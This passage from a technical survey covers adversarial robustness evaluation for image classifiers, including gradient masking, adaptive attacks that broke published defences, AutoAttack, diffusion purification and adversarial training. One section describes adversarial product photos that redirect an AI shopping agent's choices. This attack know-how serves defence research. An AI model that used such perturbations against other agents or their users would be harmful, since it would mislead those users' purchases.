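One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack proves little because the next one may succeed. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, because the attacker needs only one successful attack while the defender has to show that none exists. Checking every perturbation is also impractical. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

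When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. A good test must distinguish these cases.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Some networks learn misleading gradients during training, while obfuscated gradients come from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope or because its arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so the slope between them is zero.

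Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices at test time, so the gradient for one draw poorly predicts the gradient for the next. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off units in every layer. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten draws at each, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

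Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the stages. Fifty stages with a slope of 0.5 each give a total slope of about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty with a slope of 1.5 give about 600 million. An attacker can sometimes avoid computing gradients through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

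### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest that an attack is weak. In each, an attacker with more power does no better than one with less.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so its search has probably become stuck at a local maximum.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. The white-box attacker could run the same black-box attack, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. The designers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack on an adversarially trained version, but only 67% on examples transferred from another network.
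- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Random changes are a far less efficient way to fool a network, so the gradient must be leading the search astray.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on less than 100% of images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one.

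A defence that shows none of the five signs may still not be robust, because an attack can fail in ways that these signs do not cover.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two that came with proofs and one that was presented as robust only to black-box attacks. The remaining nine were all presented as robust to white-box attacks, although one, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, was not intended as a defence. The table gives their accuracy under the new attacks.

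| Defence | Data | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Cropping, quilting and other transformations | ImageNet | L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 9% |
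| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The L2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel. The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of them completely and Defense-GAN partly. Mądry and colleagues invented adversarial training, which trains the network on PGD examples. They had checked for all five warning signs, and the team could not reduce the method's accuracy below what they had claimed. The team could not reduce the accuracy of cascade adversarial training below its claimed level either, but that level was only 16%, at a budget where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

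A weak attack can make a defence less robust if it is used in training, as well as making its evaluation unreliable. Thermometer encoding was originally combined with adversarial training, using examples generated by an attack introduced with the defence. The new attack reduced the combined system's accuracy from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone, because the network had learned to resist an attack that rarely found the worst perturbations.

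### Thirteen defences that had tried harder

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented every one using only well-known techniques. By their account, at least three of the thirteen papers included no adaptive evaluation. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results of the attacks.

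The table shows five of the defences on CIFAR-10, all with L∞ budgets.

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

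The original tests failed for different reasons. The ensemble diversity defence had no unusual gradients, but it was tested with only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and using three random starts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts at a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

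The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus separated by jumps, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the plateaus and revealed the overall slope.

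The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training used a good attack with the wrong objective. This defence classifies an image and then uses a detector for the predicted class to check whether the image looks genuine. The attack raised the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes, which wasted much of its budget because an attacker needs to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result.

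The test of the error-correcting codes defence, a group of networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question, showed one of the five warning signs. The defence's inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image plain grey. Their code applied a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable, and the attack worked once Tramèr and colleagues removed that chain. The inventors had wrongly taken the decline in accuracy up to that budget as evidence against gradient masking.

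Another defence adds noise to an image and uses the change in its logits to detect adversarial examples. It showed no clear warning signs and had reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to a class boundary or unusually far beyond it, and the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

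Some of the ideas behind the thirteen defences may still be useful despite these results. The mixup defence, which blends each image with others before classifying it, was built on an adversarially trained network that scored 42.5% by itself. The new attack removed the robustness that mixup had appeared to add, but not the network's own. Tramèr and colleagues also chose which defences to test, so the 100% failure rate is not an estimate for all published work. But it does show that a paper's report of testing a defence with an adaptive attack is very little guarantee that the defence works. The cycle of proposing and breaking defences had begun earlier, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

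### AutoAttack

Many of these mistakes come from poor attack settings, such as too few steps or an unsuitable loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that need no tuning.

The first component maximises the cross-entropy loss using APGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. APGD begins with steps of 2ε, which cover the permitted region quickly. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

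The second component is APGD with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this is

−(zᵧ − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where zᵧ is the logit of the correct class. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, and cat correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, gives −100/200, which is again −0.5. Large logits therefore cannot make this loss saturate. AutoAttack uses a targeted form and tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

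The third component is FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth is Square, a black-box attack that needs no gradient. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Using several attacks helps because they often succeed on different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 30% under both.

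Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures were within 0.03 points of each other. Using several attacks mattered for one CIFAR-10 network, which kept 89.5% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% against APGD with the logit ratio. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% against AutoAttack, three points below its reported figure.

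The choice of loss still affects the measured robustness of modern networks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a robust CIFAR-100 network with several versions of APGD in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026). The network's measured accuracy was 44.1% with cross-entropy, 39.6% with the untargeted logit ratio and 38.8% with the targeted one, which took almost six times as long. Starting with cross-entropy and switching to the logit ratio, with a short stabilising phase in between, gave 38.9% in the shorter time.

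### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under fixed budgets, such as L∞ limits of 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also ranks models on natural corruptions such as blur, which involve no attacker. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures, and if an outside attack lowers a model's accuracy further, they publish that result.

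They admit a model only if it

- has gradients that are not generally zero,
- gives the same output every time for the same input, and
- does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules exclude most input transformations and many purifiers, which try to clean an image before classification. Croce and colleagues argue that a standard attack cannot measure such defences reliably, and they would rather exclude a good defence than overrate a bad one. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence against it. *VanillaBench* (2026) also criticises the lack of ordinary, undefended networks for comparison, which makes it hard to see how much clean accuracy each defence gives up.

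AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that meet the rules. A k-winners-take-all network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, and Square lowered its accuracy much further than the white-box attacks did. Thirty random restarts of Square reduced the figure to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result, which automates the check for one of the five warning signs.

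### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no free lunch" principle that, for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A standard package of attacks such as AutoAttack is fixed, so designers who tune a defence until the package fails may only have found a weakness in those attacks. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, present it as a minimum test.

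AutoAttack has a mode for randomised defences that averages 20 gradients at every step. Under this attack, the accuracy of nine such models was lower than their papers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases. But Sitawarin and colleagues found, when they attacked random transformations, that averaging gradients is not always enough. If preprocessing has no useful gradient, the tester has to choose a substitute for each transformation. If a defence uses a detector, an attack must both change the label and avoid the alarm, and AutoAttack only tries to change the label.

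Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Language models may weaken that conclusion, because an AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that their agent broke 75% of defences written as classroom-style exercises but only 13% of real ones taken from research. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%. These results come from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. If agents improve, designers could use them to attack every new defence many times before publication, though a failed attack by an agent would prove no more than one by a person.

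### Measuring a whole curve

Testing at a single budget can also give a misleading ranking. Suppose an attack finds the smallest harmful change for each of five images, measured in brightness levels out of 255. The results are 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 for network A, and 5, 5, 7, 7 and 7 for network B. At a budget of 4/255, A keeps 60% of its answers and B keeps all of them. At 8/255, A keeps 40% and B keeps none.

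Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose replacing the single figure with a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, for each of four norms. They run a large pool of minimum-norm attacks and take the worst result for each model. They rank each defence by its distance from the best robustness that any model in the comparison achieves at each size. With a fixed limit on queries, selected groups of these attacks matched or outperformed AutoAttack on most of the defences tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A curve also makes two of the warning signs easy to see, because robust accuracy should keep falling as perturbations grow and eventually reach zero. But the pool is still a fixed set of attacks, so it cannot replace an attack designed for the defence.

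Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, doubt that better tools will be enough. They consider even robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved after a decade, and many evaluations still careless. Defences for image classifiers are at least easier to test than those for language models, because success has a clear definition and automated attacks outperform people. With language models, the attacker can write anything, people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, and manual attacks still beat automated ones. They acknowledge the counterargument that the work is harder because it now addresses real security problems instead of artificial ones. For scientific work, they advise researchers to keep studying narrow, well-defined problems, on which they can at least measure progress.

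### Checking a published claim

A reader can apply most of these lessons to a paper without running any code.

1. Find the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. If the attacker does not know about the defence, the result applies only to attackers who never find out.
2. Compare the figure with that of an adversarially trained network on the same data at the same budget. A much higher figure needs correspondingly strong evidence.
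3. Look for an attack designed for this defence. It should target the complete system, average over any randomness and deal with any step that has no useful gradient.
4. Check that the designers kept adding steps and random starts until accuracy stopped falling, and that they counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded.
5. Look for the five warning signs, starting with the accuracy at very large budgets.
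6. See whether the code and weights are public, and search for later papers that attack the defence.
7. Treat whatever figure remains as an upper bound, and note the date and the strongest attack behind it.

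## Cleaning the input with a generative model

JPEG compression and smoothing discard detail by fixed rules. Adversarial purification replaces those rules with a generative model, a network trained on clean images to produce similar ones. The purifier g changes the input image into a similar one that is more typical of the training images, and an ordinary classifier f labels the result.

Samangouei and colleagues introduced an early purifier, Defense-GAN, in 2018. Its generator turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). For each incoming image x, the defence searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The perturbation disappears unless the generator can reproduce it. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. It moves pixels to more probable values within a small range of their input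 values. Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend completely and Defense-GAN partly.

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues attributed the weakness of earlier purifiers to their generative models, some of which produce poor images or miss much of the variety in the training data. They proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model instead.

### How DiffPure works

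A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the computer adds a random amount of noise to a clean image and the network predicts what it added. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image appears. DiffPure starts partway through this process:

1. Add noise to the incoming image up to a chosen time t, where t = 0 means no noise and t = 1 means almost nothing but noise.
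2. Run the denoiser back from t to 0 in many small steps.
3. Classify the resulting image.

The first step follows the formula

x(t) = √α(t) · x′ + √(1 − α(t)) · u,

where x′ is the attacked image, u is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a common schedule of 1,000 noising steps. After 30 steps, 1 − α is 0.012, so the image has a weight of 0.99 and the noise a weight of 0.11. After 300 steps, 1 − α is 0.606 and the weights are 0.63 and 0.78.

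After 100 steps on this schedule, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.32. Diffusion models usually store pixel values between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the noise on each pixel is about five times as large as the perturbation. But the perturbation shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image in chosen directions, while the noise mostly cancels out along the perturbation's overall direction. In that direction, the perturbation has a length of about 3.3 and the noise about 0.32. The noise alone therefore does not hide the perturbation, and the defence works only if the denoiser rebuilds the image without it.

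Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images easier to tell apart, but the theorem does not quantify how similar they have become at the chosen t. A second theorem limits the distance between the purified image and the clean original to the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t. This limit is smallest at t = 0, when there is no purification, so it explains why too much noise is harmful but does not prove that a little noise helps.

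### How much noise to add

Adding too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and adding too much erases the content. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on pages from a mock web shop. An AI agent had to pick a requested product from five, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is a visible change. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier.

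| Noise level t | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

*DiffAttack* (2023) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10 for perturbations within a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell with longer noising, and robust accuracy was highest at a moderate length.

The best noise level depends on the size of the perturbation, which the defender does not know. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore introduced SSNI, which estimates a separate level for each image. On the shop pages, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while a fixed level with the same accuracy on clean images kept 75.0%. Lin and colleagues found that when the attacker used smooth changes in brightness, SSNI's estimate was almost the same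 as for clean photos.

### From 71% to 42%

Nie and colleagues initially reported that DiffPure achieved about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.9% with a ResNet-50 and 44.4% with a larger network. They claimed gains over adversarial training of up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet.

Later evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the same budget gave very different figures. The test images and set-up details vary slightly between studies.

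| Evaluation | How the attacker got the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Identity substitution (BPDA) | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method, PGD | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier, AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier, PGD | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradient | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradient, PGD | 41.8% |

*ADBM* (2024) reported the 45.8%, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reported the last figure. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 22% with the ResNet-50 and 34% with the larger network, though on only 100 images. These results put DiffPure at about the level of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017, which kept 44.0% under AutoAttack.

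Kassis and colleagues' DiffBreak, a different kind of attack, makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural shading, so a denoiser tends to leave them in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%, both for a version of DiffPure and for a purifier that removes the noise in one step. This result is not directly comparable with the figures above, because DiffBreak limits the change by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a maximum per pixel.

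### Why the early attacks were weak

An attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, including every denoising step. The usual way to compute it stores the intermediate results of all the steps, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Du and colleagues tested another iterative purifier and found that standard software ran out of memory beyond 150 steps on a single CIFAR-10 image.

Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the purifier's path. The method needs no stored steps and is exact in theory, but in practice the computer solves the equation approximately, and Lee and Kim found that the resulting gradient guided attacks poorly. For computing gradients only, they replaced the purifier with a shortened version that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that standard software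 could differentiate it directly. The new gradient was also approximate, but attacking with it lowered measured accuracy by 27.5 points.

BPDA needs little memory, but a diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably, so the identity function is a much worse substitute for it than for JPEG compression.

Du and colleagues' framework, MEFA, gets the exact gradient by gradient checkpointing. The forward pass saves only the image and the random noise at each step. The backward pass recomputes one step at a time and multiplies the slopes together, following the chain rule. Memory for the gradient calculation stays roughly constant, but the calculation takes about twice as long. The team checked that the result matched the ordinary gradient to within about one part in a million. Switching to the exact gradient lowered accuracy most for a purifier that takes 1,500 steps and uses an energy-based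 model, another kind of generative model. Accuracy with this purifier was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under the exact attack.

Randomness in the purifier caused further errors. Like Lee and Kim, Du and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 runs of the purifier at every step of the attack, but the final accuracy measurement also needs to be repeated. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. Accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% when they purified each attacked image once, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% when they averaged over 50 purifications.

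Careless counting can also make an attack look too strong. The DiffAttack paper reported that its attack left DiffPure with 46.9% accuracy. Du and colleagues ran the attack, saved its images and purified each one 50 times, and measured 61.6% accuracy. They explain that an evaluation that stops at the first wrong label counts the attack as successful even when the random purification produced that label by chance.

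*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that randomness is also the main source of whatever robustness these purifiers have, more than removing the perturbation. Measurements by Lin and colleagues partly support this. After purification at a noise level of 0.4, the attacked photo typically still contained 62% of the energy of a smooth perturbation.

### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

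An exact attack on DiffPure can take days and requires the attacker to know the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a faster attack by someone who knows the classifier but not the purifier in front of it. The attacker builds each adversarial example through a substitute diffusion purifier that removes the noise in only three steps. The attack runs 40 steps of PGD with five random draws per step, which takes 2.3 minutes per image.

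Wang and colleagues ran the results through eight other purifiers, each placed in front of the same ResNet-50. They used 500 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table compares the attack's success rate with that of ordinary PGD on the classifier without a purifier.

| Hidden purifier | PGD on the bare classifier | PGD through the substitute purifier |
|---|---|---|
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 58.0% |
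| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| DCDefense (diffusion) | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |

The published average attack success rate of 80.4% includes the undefended classifier, but excluding it lowers the average only to 79.5%. Some of the successes are errors that the purifiers would cause even without an attack. The undefended classifier labelled all 500 clean photographs correctly, and adding DiffPure reduced its accuracy to 95.2%, so such errors could explain about 5 points of the 63.6% success rate against DiffPure.

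The substitute must resemble the target purifier. When the attacker used a mean filter as the substitute, only 7.4% of the examples fooled DiffPure. The attacker always had the real classifier, so the experiment did not test how well the attack works when both the classifier and the purifier are secret. But the results suggest that hiding the choice of purifier, or switching between purifiers at random, gives little protection.

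### A recent purifier and its claims

In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They found that tiny perturbations make its reconstructions much worse, so their purifier runs something like PGD in reverse, changing the pixels within a small limit to reduce the reconstruction error. The strongest version uses a diffusion model with the same masking and trains it further to help the classifier.

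On CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 93.1%. Its accuracy was 62.1% under 200 steps of PGD at 8/255, with 20 random draws per step, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Under AutoAttack its accuracy was 75.8%, which Dou and colleagues compare with 63.4% for an adversarially trained network. But they also cite evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. The new purifier has no lead over adversarial training when judged by the stronger PGD test.

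Even the 62.1% may be too high. Each purification step moves a pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of a gradient. The sign function has no useful slope, so the attacker can't get a useful gradient through this step. An attacker who replaces the sign with a smooth function might do better. Another reason for caution is that all these results come from the purifier's designers.

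### Web pages read by AI agents

Anyone who supplies a photo to a web shop can try to influence an AI agent that shops there. In addition to an attacker unaware of the defence, Lin and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive attacker, who optimises the photo through the defence. Their agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. Without a defence, the unaware attacker's photos made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

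The main purifier in the study, Divide-and-Conquer, adds noise up to level 0.4 where the model's attention is highest and up to 0.2 elsewhere. Lin and colleagues shortened its denoising from 200 steps to 4. DiffCAP, another purifier tested, uses a stopping rule to choose its noise level.

| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
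| Added noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion at a fixed level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise elsewhere | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The adaptive attack removed most of the protection that JPEG compression and added noise had provided. The stronger diffusion purifiers held up much better, although two of them lost about 30 points or more. The version with extra noise lost only 8 points, but it reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. The attention mask contributed nothing measurable, since accuracy under the unaware attack was about the same without it.

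Lin and colleagues present the adaptive figures as upper bounds, and their own checks suggest that a stronger attack would lower some of them. On 20 pages, running the attack for 180 steps instead of 60 and adding a restart reduced accuracy from 95% to 80% for the fixed level and from 97.5% to 95% for Divide-and-Conquer. On 10 pages, accuracy with Divide-and-Conquer rose from 70% at a budget of 8/255 to 75% at 24/255. Higher accuracy at a larger budget is one of the five warning signs, but ten pages are too few to be conclusive.

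### Running cost

Purification takes extra time for every image the system classifies. With batches of 32 images on one graphics card, Dou and colleagues measured 12.4 seconds for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 81.5 seconds on ImageNet. Their own purifiers took 11.8 to 32.9 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 27.4 to 79.3 seconds on ImageNet. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use.

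Using fewer denoising steps makes purification much faster. One run of the original 200-step Divide-and-Conquer took 45.6 seconds on a shop page, while the four-step version took 1.05 seconds and was about as accurate, both on clean pages and against the unaware attacker. Repeated runs reduce this saving. For questions about text in photographs, the four-step purifier did best with a vote over 20 runs, which takes about 28 seconds per photograph at 1.41 seconds per run.

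### Typical content in place of real content

Nie and colleagues argued that because diffusion models generate realistic and varied images, purified images will closely follow the distribution of clean data. But an image can follow that distribution without being faithful to the original. If a purifier turned an unusual bird into a common one, the image would look natural and the classifier would confidently identify the wrong bird.

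Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a wing marking appears on 1 in 100 birds in the training images. The purifier adds noise to a photo of a bird with the marking, and a marked bird is ten times as likely as an unmarked one to produce the resulting noisy picture. The odds in favour of the marking are then 10 × 1/99, or about 0.1, so an ideal denoiser would keep the marking in about 9% of runs. A majority vote over many runs would remove it almost every time.

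Several experiments have measured a loss of image content during purification. Du and colleagues purified clean CIFAR-10 photographs with models trained on different datasets. The classifier's accuracy was 95.1% without purification, 90.8% after purification by a model trained on CIFAR-10, and 82.8% after purification by one trained on pictures of food. Wang and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers make structured changes to clean images and seldom restore a perturbed image to its original state.

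Purification is especially likely to damage small text. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs to the diffusion model's input size of 256 by 256 pixels, the agent's accuracy on questions about text fell by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points when they purified the photographs in overlapping tiles at full resolution. Nearly all of the loss at full resolution came from the tiles that contained the text, so leaving the rest of the image unpurified would not have helped.

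None of these measurements distinguishes rare content from common content of the same size and kind. The claim that purifiers replace rare details with typical ones therefore still rests on reasoning about how the models work, rather than on a direct count.

One proposed remedy steers the denoiser towards the incoming image at every step. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes this as a way to add noise to the image for longer while keeping the result similar to the input. But the incoming image contains the perturbation, so the steering may restore some of it. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a purifier of this type, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA and 24.1% under their own attack, where DiffPure's accuracy was about twice as high.

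## Training on adversarial examples, and distilling from a robust teacher

Adversarial training changes the classifier by training it on perturbed images, whereas purification tries to clean the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues tried adversarial training on a digit classifier in 2013, and later researchers used FGSM to produce the perturbed images with little computation. Mądry and colleagues stated exactly what such training should achieve, and replaced FGSM with PGD.

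### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss J on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their correct labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

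For CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, to find a δ that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower that loss.

When the same image comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point and faces the updated network.

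The four-pixel classifier used earlier illustrates a training step, with a one-step attack in place of PGD. Its weights are (3, −2, 0, 1), and a positive score means cat. A picture of a cat with pixels (0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.10) scores 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the attacker darkens the first and fourth pixels and brightens the second. The picture becomes (0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0) and scores −0.2, so it is classified as a dog. Training then updates the weights on this altered picture. With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, each weight rises by 0.55 times the value of its pixel, which gives (3.22, −1.62, 0.44, 1). The altered picture now scores 0.51. If the attacker searches again, darkening the third pixel now lowers the score too, but only to 0.47, so the picture is still classified as a cat.

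Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

A robust network must keep its class boundaries outside a box around each image, which requires more complicated boundaries than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues found that small digit networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify clean digits. For CIFAR-10 they used a network ten times as wide as the standard design.

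### Why this defence held up

Athalye and colleagues, who broke most of the defences from ICLR 2018, could not reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack below the published level. Adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or repeated processing to the classifier, so an attacker can use its gradients directly, without approximating or averaging them. Training also uses much the same search for adversarial examples that a white-box attacker will later run. A network could resist this search through distorted gradients alone only if they sent it in the wrong direction over several steps, from a different starting point each time.

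Stronger attacks lowered accuracy more, as they should in a sound evaluation. On CIFAR-10, white-box PGD did more damage than FGSM or any of the transfer attacks. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% after 100 steps from 20 starting points. FGSM alone reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack the networks. Even AutoAttack later lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly.

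"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a small value of its training objective as a guarantee that no permitted attack can succeed. That would be true if training found the exact maximum loss under permitted attacks for every image the network will ever receive. Training finds only approximate maxima for the training images, so the case for adversarial training rests on the failure of many attacks against the trained networks.

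### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the trainer direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. They divided the robust error into two parts:

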